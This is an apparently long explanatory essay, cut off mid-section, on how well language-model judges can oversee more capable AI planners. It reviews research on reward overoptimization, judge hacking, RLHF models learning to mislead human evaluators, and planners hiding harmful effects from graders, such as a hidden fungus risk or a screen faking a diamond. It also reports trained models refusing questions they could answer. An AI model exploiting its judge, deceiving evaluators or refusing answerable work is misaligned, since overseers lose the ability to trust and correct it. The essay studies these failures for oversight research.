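In a fully specified world, even a very simple judge can check a highly capable planner's work. Researchers in automated planning describe such worlds in a formal language called PDDL. A task has a starting state s₀, a set of goal states G and a rule γ(s, a) that gives the state resulting from action a in state s, or no result if a isn't possible in s. A plan a₁, …, a_T is valid if every action is possible in the state where it is taken and the final state s_T is in G. A validator program checks this one step at a time.

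In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) used a validator to check plans for tasks such as moving hospital patients between wards. A transfer leaves a bed dirty, so a plan that ignores this may fail several steps later. A model that wrote such a plan might not notice the problem, but the validator would identify the first impossible action and what was wrong with it.

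If the model of the world includes harmful states, the validator can check for those too. The plan fixes every choice, and each step in such a simple world has only one possible result, so the validator has to check only one sequence of states rather than countless possible circumstances.

All this depends on how complete the formal model is. Suppose the model includes only one effect of releasing the fungus, that the wheat recovers. The validator will correctly report that, in the model, the plan reaches its goal without entering a harmful state, but the grasses will still die. The error is now in the model rather than the judge, and a person or another system still has to judge whether the model leaves out anything important.

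Mathematics is the best case for machine checking because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on predictions about the physical world. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), many come with Lean proofs, which a computer can verify however capable the model is. Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

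The other manuscripts need expert readers. OpenAI says that the results without formal proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026), and mathematicians can miss errors. In the nineteenth century, they accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw, even though Kempe was not trying to deceive anybody. A manuscript by a model that knows more than its readers could be harder to check than Kempe's.

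Plans resemble the second group of manuscripts. It may be possible to check parts of a plan formally, such as whether a budget adds up or a schedule is possible. But nobody has formally stated what "this causes no serious harm" means for a wheat-growing region, let alone proved that a plan meets that condition.

### Language models as checkers

Formal planning is also a good test of language models as judges, because a validator supplies the right answers. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University did much of the early work. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati had GPT-4 check 100 plans for stacking blocks. GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. When it revised its plans using its own criticism, 55 out of 100 ended up valid, compared with 88 when a validator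 supplied the feedback.

GPT-4 was checking a claim that a simple program can check perfectly. So a language model may not reliably follow a method of checking even when the method is easy.

GPT-4 is now very old, and later models plan much better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues report that reasoning models are markedly better at this kind of planning, though early ones remained unreliable on larger problems. Their experiment used older models that don't reason at length before answering, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It tested planning more than judging, but one version added a judge that reviewed each proposed action before the agent took it.

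The judge was another copy of the same model, with the same information. With the judge, an impossible action ended 66% of runs on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without it. The judge did reject proposals, but each rejection used up one of the agent's limited turns, so 15% of runs ran out of turns, compared with 0.6% without the judge. In this setting, the judge mostly caused delay. These results don't show how a stronger judge, or one that could query the state itself, would have done.

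The experiment also included tasks with no solution, such as delivering a package in a city whose only truck the researchers had removed. Recognising that no plan can work resembles recognising that a plan has no harmful effects, because both require ruling out every possibility. The models recognised that these tasks were impossible in only 32 of 360 runs (8.9%), and they wrongly called a task impossible just once in 1,440 runs on solvable tasks. This doesn't prove that they had trouble ruling out every possibility, since they may have been inclined to attempt whatever they were given, but that inclination would also be a problem in a judge.

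Outside formal worlds, a judge may be able to check an answer only by working out its own. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied this in *No Free Labels*, using 160 difficult questions written by finance professionals and some harder questions from an existing benchmark. Experts graded 1,200 answers from various models, and then language models graded the same answers. Without a correct reference answer, these judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves.

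This could be partly because some questions are hard for everyone to grade. But expert-written reference answers largely fixed the problem, which suggests that the judges could compare answers well and mainly lacked knowledge. On questions like these, a judge gets little of the advantage Leike described, because it can't test an answer about accounting rules the way it can test a program. Much of the fungus plan can't be tested that way either, and there is no reference answer to give the judge.

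Better planners also make mistakes that are harder to see. In experiments with 14 open models and GPT-4o on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, checkers detected errors by weak models more easily than errors by strong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites an earlier finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. Their skill as critics fits Leike's hope that people will use strong models to check other strong models.

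However, a judge that reasons like the planner may overlook the planner's mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on about 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about 4%. If they are wrong on exactly the same questions, that figure rises to 20%, and the judge will catch none of the planner's mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models will often agree because both are usually right, so the measure of similarity adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

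So replacing a judge with a stronger model may narrow the capability gap but increase the number of errors the judge shares with the planner. The study used questions with known answers and did not test judges of long plans. Still, its results are a reason to choose a judge partly for how much its errors differ from the planner's, and to be less reassured when several leading models approve the same plan.

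### How the capability gap affects oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how quickly a weaker overseer fails as the overseen system gets stronger. They treated oversight as a game between the two and measured skill with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, its expected score is

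1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1. Equal players each score 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or about ten wins in eleven games.

A model's rating as an overseer can't be read directly from its general rating. The researchers assumed that skill in a particular oversight game rises with general capability, except where a model is too weak to play properly or so capable that further capability no longer helps. They fitted this pattern for four games: the party game Mafia, a debate, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) note in *Thinking Out Loud* that the results varied greatly between the games. Some games favoured the overseer and others the system it oversaw.

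Engels and colleagues then considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. When the final system was 400 general Elo points above the first overseer, the calculated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the war game. The chances fell further for stronger systems. The backdoor game is probably the closest of the four to judging a plan that may conceal something harmful.

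The value of a chain of oversight steps depends on whether the overseer's job is easier than its opponent's. Suppose that skill at a game rises point for point with general capability, but the overseer's role is worth an extra 400 points. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger in one step would then succeed 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each would succeed 76% of the time and both 58% of the time. Eight steps of 50 points would all succeed only 37% of the time, because each step is another opportunity to fail. If the role gave no advantage, using two steps instead of one would lower the success rate from 9% to 6%.

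The percentages for the four games were calculated from curves fitted to models that are now old, not from observed failures of a deployed judge. The games also have definite winners, while many plans have no such clear result. Still, the games make Leike's principle measurable, at least for tasks where people know who won. If a certain kind of plan is much easier to check than to devise, an overseer should beat an equally capable opponent by a wide margin. Developers could test for that margin on plans people can still grade before trusting the judge with a stronger planner.

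## Why are the plans a judge rates highest often worse than they look?

Tests of a judge usually measure how often it is right across a whole set of plans, but people carry out only the plan it rates highest. A plan can get a high rating because it is good or because the judge made a mistake in its favour. Such mistakes are therefore more common among the top-rated plans than in the whole set, even if the judge is right on average and nobody is trying to fool it.

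### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error that averages zero and has a typical size (standard deviation) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst overestimates the recommended option's value by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average overestimate is 1.54.

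Options of equal value are the worst case, because only error separates them. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the best option wins 73% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.54. (Smith and Winkler first printed 0.22, and raised it in their *Correction to* the paper (2007) after a reader noticed a mistake in their simulation.)

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that choosing the highest score never leads to underestimates on average. Let J be a plan's score and V its true value. Let c be the chosen plan and b the plan that is truly best. Then

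J(c) − V(c) ≥ J(c) − V(b) ≥ J(b) − V(b)

The judge overestimates c by at least as much as it overestimates b, because b is worth at least as much as c and c scored at least as high as b. If the judge has no general bias, its error on b averages zero, so its overestimate of c averages zero or more.

Now suppose a judge scores many plans whose true values differ, and each score is the true value plus an independent error:

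J = V + ε

Let a plan's value V and the judge's error ε each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 plans scores about 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of that score is error and the plan is worth about 1.77.

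| Plans considered | Average score of the top-rated plan | Its average true value | Average true value of the best plan available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The judge is still well worth using here. A plan chosen at random is worth 0 on average, and the judge's top-rated plan keeps improving as the judge rates more plans. People who believe the score will be disappointed, but no worse off than if they had ignored it.

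A less accurate judge is worse in two ways. In general, the expected value of a plan with score J is

J × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_ε²)

where σ_V and σ_ε are the standard deviations of value and error. If a wider capability gap raised σ_ε from 1 to 3, only a tenth of each score would be value. The best of 100 plans would then score 7.93 and be worth 0.79. It would look more than twice as good as the more accurate judge's winner, and be worth less than half as much.

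Errors that plans share matter less. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share an assumption, such as how much oil a field contains, and that this overlap reduces the disappointment that comes from picking the highest estimate.

### Marking the scores down

Smith and Winkler correct the scores by treating each one as a noisy measurement and combining it with what was already known about plans of that kind. In the example with equal spreads, this halves every score. The same plan still ranks first, but people now expect 1.77 from it and can compare it fairly with leaving things as they are.

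Correcting the scores can change which plan ranks first if the judge is less reliable about some plans than others. Suppose a plan to spray a familiar fungicide scores 2, and the judge's errors on such plans have a standard deviation of 0.5. The engineered fungus scores 3, but the errors on plans like it have a standard deviation of 2. If true values still have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6 for the fungicide and 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 for the fungus, so the fungicide is the better choice.

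Ben-Haim notes that it is unclear where these numbers would come from. Developers can estimate the judge's errors on ordinary plans from past results, but they have no such results for plans that no person can grade. Alex Turner raises a further problem in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*. A very wide search will tend to find the plans for which the assumed numbers are most wrong. For instance, it might find a plan that gets only a small discount because it resembles familiar ones, but that differs from them in the one respect that matters.

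### When a few errors are enormous

Normal distributions produce very few extreme values. Other distributions produce many more, and a judge whose errors follow one of those can be nearly useless for picking out the best plan. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied this case. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

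An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed and independent of a plan's value, the average value of plans that score above a threshold approaches the average of all plans as the threshold rises without limit. The proof also requires two technical conditions, mainly that extreme values are much rarer than extreme errors.

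If true values and errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a plan that scores 10 usually has a true value near 5 and an error near 5, because an error of 10 is so unlikely. Plans that score above 10 are then worth 5.1 on average, though only about one plan in a trillion scores that high. If the errors instead follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, about one plan in 900 scores above 10. These scores nearly always come from a single huge error, so the plans are worth only about 0.3 on average. Plans that score above 100 are worth even less, about 0.03 on average.

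To test whether real judges make errors like this, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are language models adapted to predict, as a number, how well people would rate a text. They had the models score tens of thousands of texts and also searched for strings of words that would get unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But the models were small even by 2024 standards, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

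Light tails are also not enough on their own. The reassuring half of the theory, in which stricter selection keeps finding better plans, assumes that the errors are independent of the plan's value. Kwa and colleagues think real judges violate this assumption. They describe a judge that is exactly right about very good and very bad plans but makes sizeable errors on middling ones, with no bias in either direction. The highest scores then nearly all go to middling plans that got lucky, because plans good enough to earn such scores honestly are far rarer. (They say the average value of the accepted plans falls to 0 in this example. It actually approaches 1, the top of the middling range, but either way selection stops helping.)

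Most language models that judge plans score them on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, which prevents enormous overestimates. But a fixed scale also has a lowest score. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, which would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. Similarly, a judge that gives 0 to a failed harvest can't give a lower score to the extinction of several grasses, so averaging its scores over possible outcomes would treat the two as equally bad.

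### One flaw in a thousand

In all these examples, picking the highest-rated plan at worst fails to help. But it can do real damage if the mistakes that raise a plan's score tend to come with serious harm.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a dangerous flaw that the judge can't see, and that these plans outscore every sound plan. The top-rated plan is then flawed whenever the candidates include at least one flawed plan. With n candidates, the chance of this is

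1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 1% for 10 candidates, 10% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. In every case, a test on randomly chosen plans would show the judge to be 99.9% reliable.

In the earlier table, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raised the true value of the chosen plan by about half a standard deviation. Here it raises the chance of a hidden disaster from 10% to 63%. If both are true of the same judge, the added risk from the wider search far outweighs the gain.

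The example depends on flawed plans getting better scores. If the flaw had no effect on the score, the chosen plan would be flawed 0.1% of the time however many candidates there were. If flawed plans scored a moderate two standard deviations higher than sound ones on average, the chosen plan would be flawed about 11% of the time with 1,000 candidates and 58% of the time with 100,000.

A plan's benefit and its harm often have the same cause. A fungus that spreads easily will clear the wheat disease from more of the field, so the plan that uses it will list a larger expected harvest. But the fungus is also more likely to reach wild grasses. Similarly, a plan may cost less because it skips a precaution. When plans state the benefit but not the harm, a judge that picks the one with the largest benefit will also tend to pick a more harmful one.

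### Three ways to approve a bad plan

A judge can wrongly approve a plan by accident, through a search that isn't meant to fool anyone, or because the planner is aiming for a high rating. The approved plan may be identical in all three cases, but people need different evidence about the judge in each.

A judge can overrate a plan by accident, even when nobody has selected that plan from a larger set. For example, an agronomist might honestly propose one fungus, and the judge might overlook the grasses. People can estimate how often this happens by testing the judge on a random sample of plans like the agronomist's.

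In the search case, a program generates 5,000 variants of the fungus and keeps the one that scores highest. The winner is likely to be one that the judge has overrated, even though no variant was written to mislead. Testers who examined a random sample of variants would greatly underestimate the danger. They would have to repeat the whole search many times and examine the winners.

A planner that aims for a high rating can create a flawed plan deliberately instead of coming across one by chance. It can leave out the greenhouse result because it predicts the judge would object, or design a plan around something the judge is known to miss. False approval then depends mainly on how well the planner can predict the judge's response, and hardly at all on how rare such plans are among random ones, so it should become more common as the capability gap widens.

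Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, connected the last two cases in a 2014 thought experiment. A malicious superintelligence has to design possible futures and show them to people, who inspect each one and decide whether to bring it about. The AI can't lie about what a future contains, but it chooses which futures to show. A future is far too complicated for people to inspect in full, so the AI can design one that looks irresistible everywhere they are likely to look and contains terrible suffering everywhere else. Armstrong called such a future a "siren world".

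He then removed the AI from the argument. If siren worlds are possible, they exist among all possible futures whether or not anybody designs them. Someone who searched every future for the one inspectors liked best could therefore find a siren world even if nobody meant any harm.

Armstrong accepted that good futures might be more common than siren worlds, because concealing suffering takes extra machinery, but he thought an unlimited search would still go wrong. Its winner would probably be what he called a "marketing world", which hides no deliberate evil but is designed entirely to impress. He imagined two superintelligences competing to look good to an outside observer. One looks after independent people who really are happy, and the other controls puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything. The puppets will score better, because the happy people won't spend all their time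 showing that they are happy.

Armstrong preferred to limit the search. People could set a standard, then choose at random among the futures that meet it or take the first one they find. Or they could consider only the futures that result from 25 yes-or-no decisions they think are important, about 33 million in all. He thought a set that small was unlikely to contain a marketing world, provided none of the decisions was to switch on an AI that was trying to impress the inspectors.

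The benefit of a fixed standard depends on how high it is. In the earlier case, one plan in 1,000 has a hidden flaw, and all the flawed plans score extremely well. If one sound plan in 10 meets the standard, a plan chosen at random from those that pass has about a 1% chance of being flawed. If only one sound plan in 10,000 meets it, that chance rises to about 91%. People facing a hard problem will be tempted to set a demanding standard, but in this case most of the plans that passed it would be flawed.

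### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more concrete version of the search problem. An AI system operates the defences of a vault that contains a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Another part searches for sequences after which the cameras will still show the diamond. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if they like what they see.

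Many sequences keep the diamond safe. But some let a thief take it and leave the cameras showing a picture of it. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* illustrates the problem with a screen placed in front of the lens. The search scores both kinds of plan equally, because both end with the right video. If putting up a screen is easier than stopping a skilled thief, a wide search may well select a plan that uses the screen.

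In the terms used for the fungus, this is mainly a description error, because two very different outcomes produce the same video. The people have good values and may understand exactly what the video shows. A better predictor doesn't help, since it will forecast the fake picture just as accurately as the real one.

What makes the example hopeful is that the missing fact may exist inside the system. To predict what the cameras will show, the predictor may have to represent the screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how to train such a model to report what it knows about events off camera. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes later work on the same task of telling a safe diamond from one that only appears to be safe. (ARC is Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge".)

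A language model that reads a written plan has much the same problem as the people who watch the video, because a safe fungus and a dangerous one can fit the same description. The planner may have worked out what happens to the grasses, but the judge can't use that information unless it receives it.

### Turner's case against aiming at the grade

If searching for a high rating is dangerous, it seems unwise to build an AI system that wants one. Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument in 2022 about a common design in which an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" evaluates them. He used making diamonds as his example of a goal. His argument has roughly these steps:

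1. The actor's aim is to find plans that the grader will rate as highly as possible.
2. A high rating for diamond production is different from diamonds, and some plans would get the rating without producing any.
3. A capable actor can consider an enormous number of plans, so the design is safe only if the grader doesn't greatly overrate any of them.
4. Nobody will manage to build a grader that reliable.
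5. The actor will therefore find a plan that exploits the grader, and won't mind that it produces no diamonds.

The first step describes the design, and the second is hard to dispute. Most of the disagreement is about the next two. Turner was about 95% confident that people would not train a grader that was secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat more intelligent. He gave no figure for a grader weaker than the actor, but his confidence would presumably be higher. He also advised against trying to fix the design by adding graders or using cleverer ones.

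Turner illustrated his alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care most about doing what she would judge to be hard work. A clever enough boy would then look for ways to fool her, and she would have to see through every trick he could think of. Or she could make him care about working hard. He might still sometimes misjudge what hard work requires, but he would have no reason to look for mistakes in her judgment.

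The same applies to mistakes in the boy's own judgement. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences*, Turner argues that an agent that wants diamonds will try not to fool itself about them, because that would lead to fewer diamonds. He accepts that such an agent still suffers from the optimizer's curse, but thinks its severity varies. For example, if he is grumpy while considering one of three research projects, he may choose badly, but he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him.

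His argument targets agents whose actual goal is the evaluation, including "approval-directed" agents that can choose from a wide range of actions. He doesn't object to using grades as rewards during training, because he thinks a reward shapes what an agent comes to want, and an agent rewarded for collecting diamonds may end up wanting diamonds rather than the reward. He also doesn't object to someone thinking of a few plans and picking the one that seems best. So the argument applies to a language model judge only if the planner is trying to win the judge's approval.

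### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, agreed that an agent might trick its grader, but his main reply was that Turner's alternative has a similar problem. He argued that any useful AI system will choose its plans by some very demanding process, and people have to make sure that process favours good outcomes. People who try to give an agent good values may give it slightly wrong ones.

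In the story of the mother and son, Shah imagined a boy who values things that require hard work. He enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. In the diamond example, Shah imagined people rewarding an AI system for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, which they mistook for real ones. The system might then come to value pictures, and would pursue them without meaning to deceive anyone. To avoid this, people would have to evaluate its plans correctly during training, which Turner said they would never be able to do.

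Turner answered that values don't need to be exactly right. A student who cares a little more about grades and one who cares a little more about learning will both do well at school, and a person who loses a small part of their liking for sweets still likes sweets. Errors matter much more in a grader that an agent is trying to exploit, because one large error can be enough. Shah agreed that values don't need to be perfect but said that graders don't either, as long as the agent can't exploit their mistakes. A grader could also be given much more than the finished plan, including the reasoning behind it, and could reject any plan that would make the agent far more capable without improving the grader to match.

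Another participant restated Turner's case by counting the problems people would have to solve. They would have to give a ratings-seeking agent that aim and also build a grader it can't exploit, whereas they would only have to give an agent with its own values the right ones. Shah replied that both problems come from a deeper one, the difficulty of accurately evaluating the plans a model produces, and that solving it would make either kind of agent safe. Both thought it was not obvious which approach was more promising. The other participant still leaned toward instilled values, while Shah, if forced to choose, leaned toward the ratings-seeking agent because people don't yet know what values they would want to instill.

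Shah also questioned the idea that an agent is safer if it considers only two or three plans. The safety of those plans depends on how the agent came up with them, since it doesn't choose them at random. Suppose earlier training has favoured flawed plans so strongly that one in five of the agent's proposals now has the hidden flaw. If flawed plans still outscore sound ones, the best-rated of just three proposals will be flawed 49% of the time, because most of the selection took place before the judge saw any of them.

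Shah allowed that a short list could be safer for other reasons. An agent might propose only plans very similar to ones people have already tried, so people would have a good idea of what will happen. He thought this would help for a while, but that people would eventually want plans that were truly new. He suspected that if the list is safe instead because its plans weren't selected very strongly, the agent isn't very capable.

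### What would decide between them

Shah conceded in passing that people might get by with an "80% solution" to evaluating plans if they were instilling values in an agent, but might need one that was better than 99% if the agent was trying to get high ratings. If he is right, Turner's distinction is very important in practice, even if both approaches depend on the same underlying ability. It matters much less if both approaches need 99%.

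Researchers could test this on tasks where a program can check the true outcome. They could build judges that correctly assess 80%, 90% and 99% of the plans they see, train planners with each one, and then give the planners more search time or capability. If Turner is right, many planners trained with a mediocre judge will keep producing good outcomes, because their values are only slightly off. Shah worries that small errors in their values will do more damage as the planners become more capable.

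Anyone relying on the ratings would also need to know what each planner is aiming for, since a planner trained on ratings could end up pursuing either high ratings or good outcomes. One test is to tell the planner about a flaw in the judge that would earn a useless plan a high rating. Only a planner pursuing ratings would have a reason to exploit the flaw. However, a capable planner might recognise the test and avoid exploiting the flaw until it found one that nobody else knew about.

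Shah's point about short lists is easier to check. Researchers could repeatedly give the judge three plans from a planner that has trained on its ratings, do the same with a similar planner that hasn't, and compare how often the judge's favourite has a hidden flaw. If the rates are about equal, keeping the list short does offer protection. If the favourite is flawed much more often with the trained planner, the number of candidates greatly understates the selection pressure, and developers would need to know how the planner learned to write plans before they could trust the judge's choice.

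## What happens when models are trained to win a language model's approval?

A planner trained on a judge's ratings can learn to exploit a rare mistake by the judge in most of its plans. *Overoptimization* is pursuing a rating so far that the rating keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Nearly all experiments on overoptimization use tasks with known answers, such as school mathematics.

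### Approval without improvement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth instead. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimized a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores, either by picking the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

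With both methods, the true score rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's score went on rising. For picking the best of n answers, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where R is the improvement over an unselected answer and d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones (d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best number of candidates would be about 150, and picking from 24 million would be no better than taking an answer at random. The researchers chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

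The simplest models of selection assume that errors are normally distributed and independent of value, and they do not predict such a fall. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that their reward models' errors must have violated those assumptions. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

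Larger reward models were more reliable under optimization. Among the models being trained, one with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between apparent and true scores was, surprisingly, almost the same for both. This is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about capable planners, but the comparison covers only two sizes, both small.

This experiment used a model's opinion as the ground truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) instead used tasks with right answers and human evaluators. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on what people prefer.) In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. A reward model trained on human judgements supplied its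 reward. In the other task, the model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Training raised people's approval rate for the model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more accurate. Training with the reward model made for the question-answering task raised the share of wrong answers that people approved from 41% to 65%. People's overall error rate in judging answers rose from 43% to 58.5%, when random guessing would give 50%.

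The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions, although nobody had rewarded it for misleading anyone. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had been nearly perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these unplanned errors.

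The evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which most people can't read that quickly. They would surely have done better with an hour. But a judge that is weaker than the planner, or sees only a description of the plan, has a similar problem because it can't check everything the planner could have got wrong.

### A better judge or a smaller gap?

If the capability gap determines how quickly a planner learns to exploit its judge, developers will have to keep improving judges as planners improve. If the judge's own accuracy matters more, a sufficiently accurate judge might work for several generations of planners.

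Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these two explanations by training small models against judges of various sizes. The models solved school mathematics problems. The judge read the problem and the solution, without the right answer, and said whether the solution was correct. These are the averages for a model with 0.5 billion parameters on problems that it had not trained on, before training and after 150 steps:

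| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

None of the twelve combinations of model and judge improved average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. To test whether the models could improve at all, Wang repeated the training with correctness as the reward. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then improved by 5.4 points, which suggests that the judges had held it back. The smaller model still showed no clear gain.

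The accepted errors were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one solution that the judge with 7 billion parameters approved, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

To compare judges that start with different error rates, Wang calculated

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ and F are the shares of wrong answers that the judge approves before and after training. For the larger model and the strongest judge, false approvals went from 22% to 54% of wrong answers, so h was about 0.41. In other words, training had defeated about two-fifths of the judge's original ability to catch errors. With the weakest judges, h was close to 1.

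Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended with lower values of h. A judge's advantage over the model it was judging explained less. A judge with 3 billion parameters had a bigger advantage over the 0.5-billion model than the 7-billion judge had over the 1.5-billion model, yet the 3-billion judge reached h = 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. Size also predicts h poorly across model families. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from different developers, all judging the same small model, ended with h at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

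This favours accuracy over the gap as an explanation, but Wang says that twelve combinations are too few to separate them formally. More importantly, nearly all of the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, and the one smaller judge could solve the problems about as well as its model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about planners that are clearly more capable than their judges. Wang cites another 2026 study, on debate training, in which the judge started out weaker than the model, and the exploitation happened faster when the judge was made even weaker.

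### Which of a judge's mistakes spread

A planner trained on a judge's ratings will later write plans that the judge never rated during training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied which of a judge's mistakes carry over to new cases. In 814 training runs, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned half a point, and a rejected answer earned zero.

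When a judge wrongly accepted an individual answer, the model mostly memorized that answer to that question. On training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the models trained to win their approval 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

A judge's mistakes did spread when they covered a whole kind of question. With the default threshold, one judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models trained with it never learned to say "I don't know", so the researchers made it stricter. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the Llama model answered correctly. The stricter judge rejected eleven of these correct answers. On new questions after training, the model declined to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before training. It still named the capitals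 of present-day countries, and when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right former capital 94% of the time.

Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by changing only the verdicts on those twelve answers. With a less strict grader, the model refused 5% of the other former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when the grader rejected all twelve. The model also refused most of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

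A panel of five judges didn't help, because the judges mistakenly had low confidence in the same answers. Their majority vote still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the models trained on it refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals they knew.

Overall figures did not reveal the problem either, because models trained by the judges refused about as many questions as models whose correct answers had been rejected at random. A developer would have had to break the refusals down by subject to notice the problem.

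One alternative needed no judge and worked better than the strict judge. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 were the same, they rewarded that answer, and otherwise they rewarded "I don't know". On average, this did almost as well as training on the real answers, and the models declined to answer only about a tenth of the questions about former capitals. The method helps a model use information it already has. It would not help with the wheat fungus if the planner called the fungus safe in every sample.

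These mistakes were wrong rejections. A judge of plans would make the equivalent mistake if it rejected nearly every proposal involving an engineered organism. A planner might then stop proposing them, including the good ones. There is less evidence on false approval. Isolated false approvals did not affect answers to other questions, but when a grader favoured long answers, models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A judge that overlooks effects outside the wheat field makes the same mistake about every plan with such effects, so I expect the mistake's effect to spread to new plans.

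 Yue and Vance tested only short factual questions, though, and their one attempt at a different kind of task was inconclusive.

### Predicting the first flaw a model exploits

Developers could prepare better if they knew in advance which of a judge's flaws a model would find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple measure called exposure:

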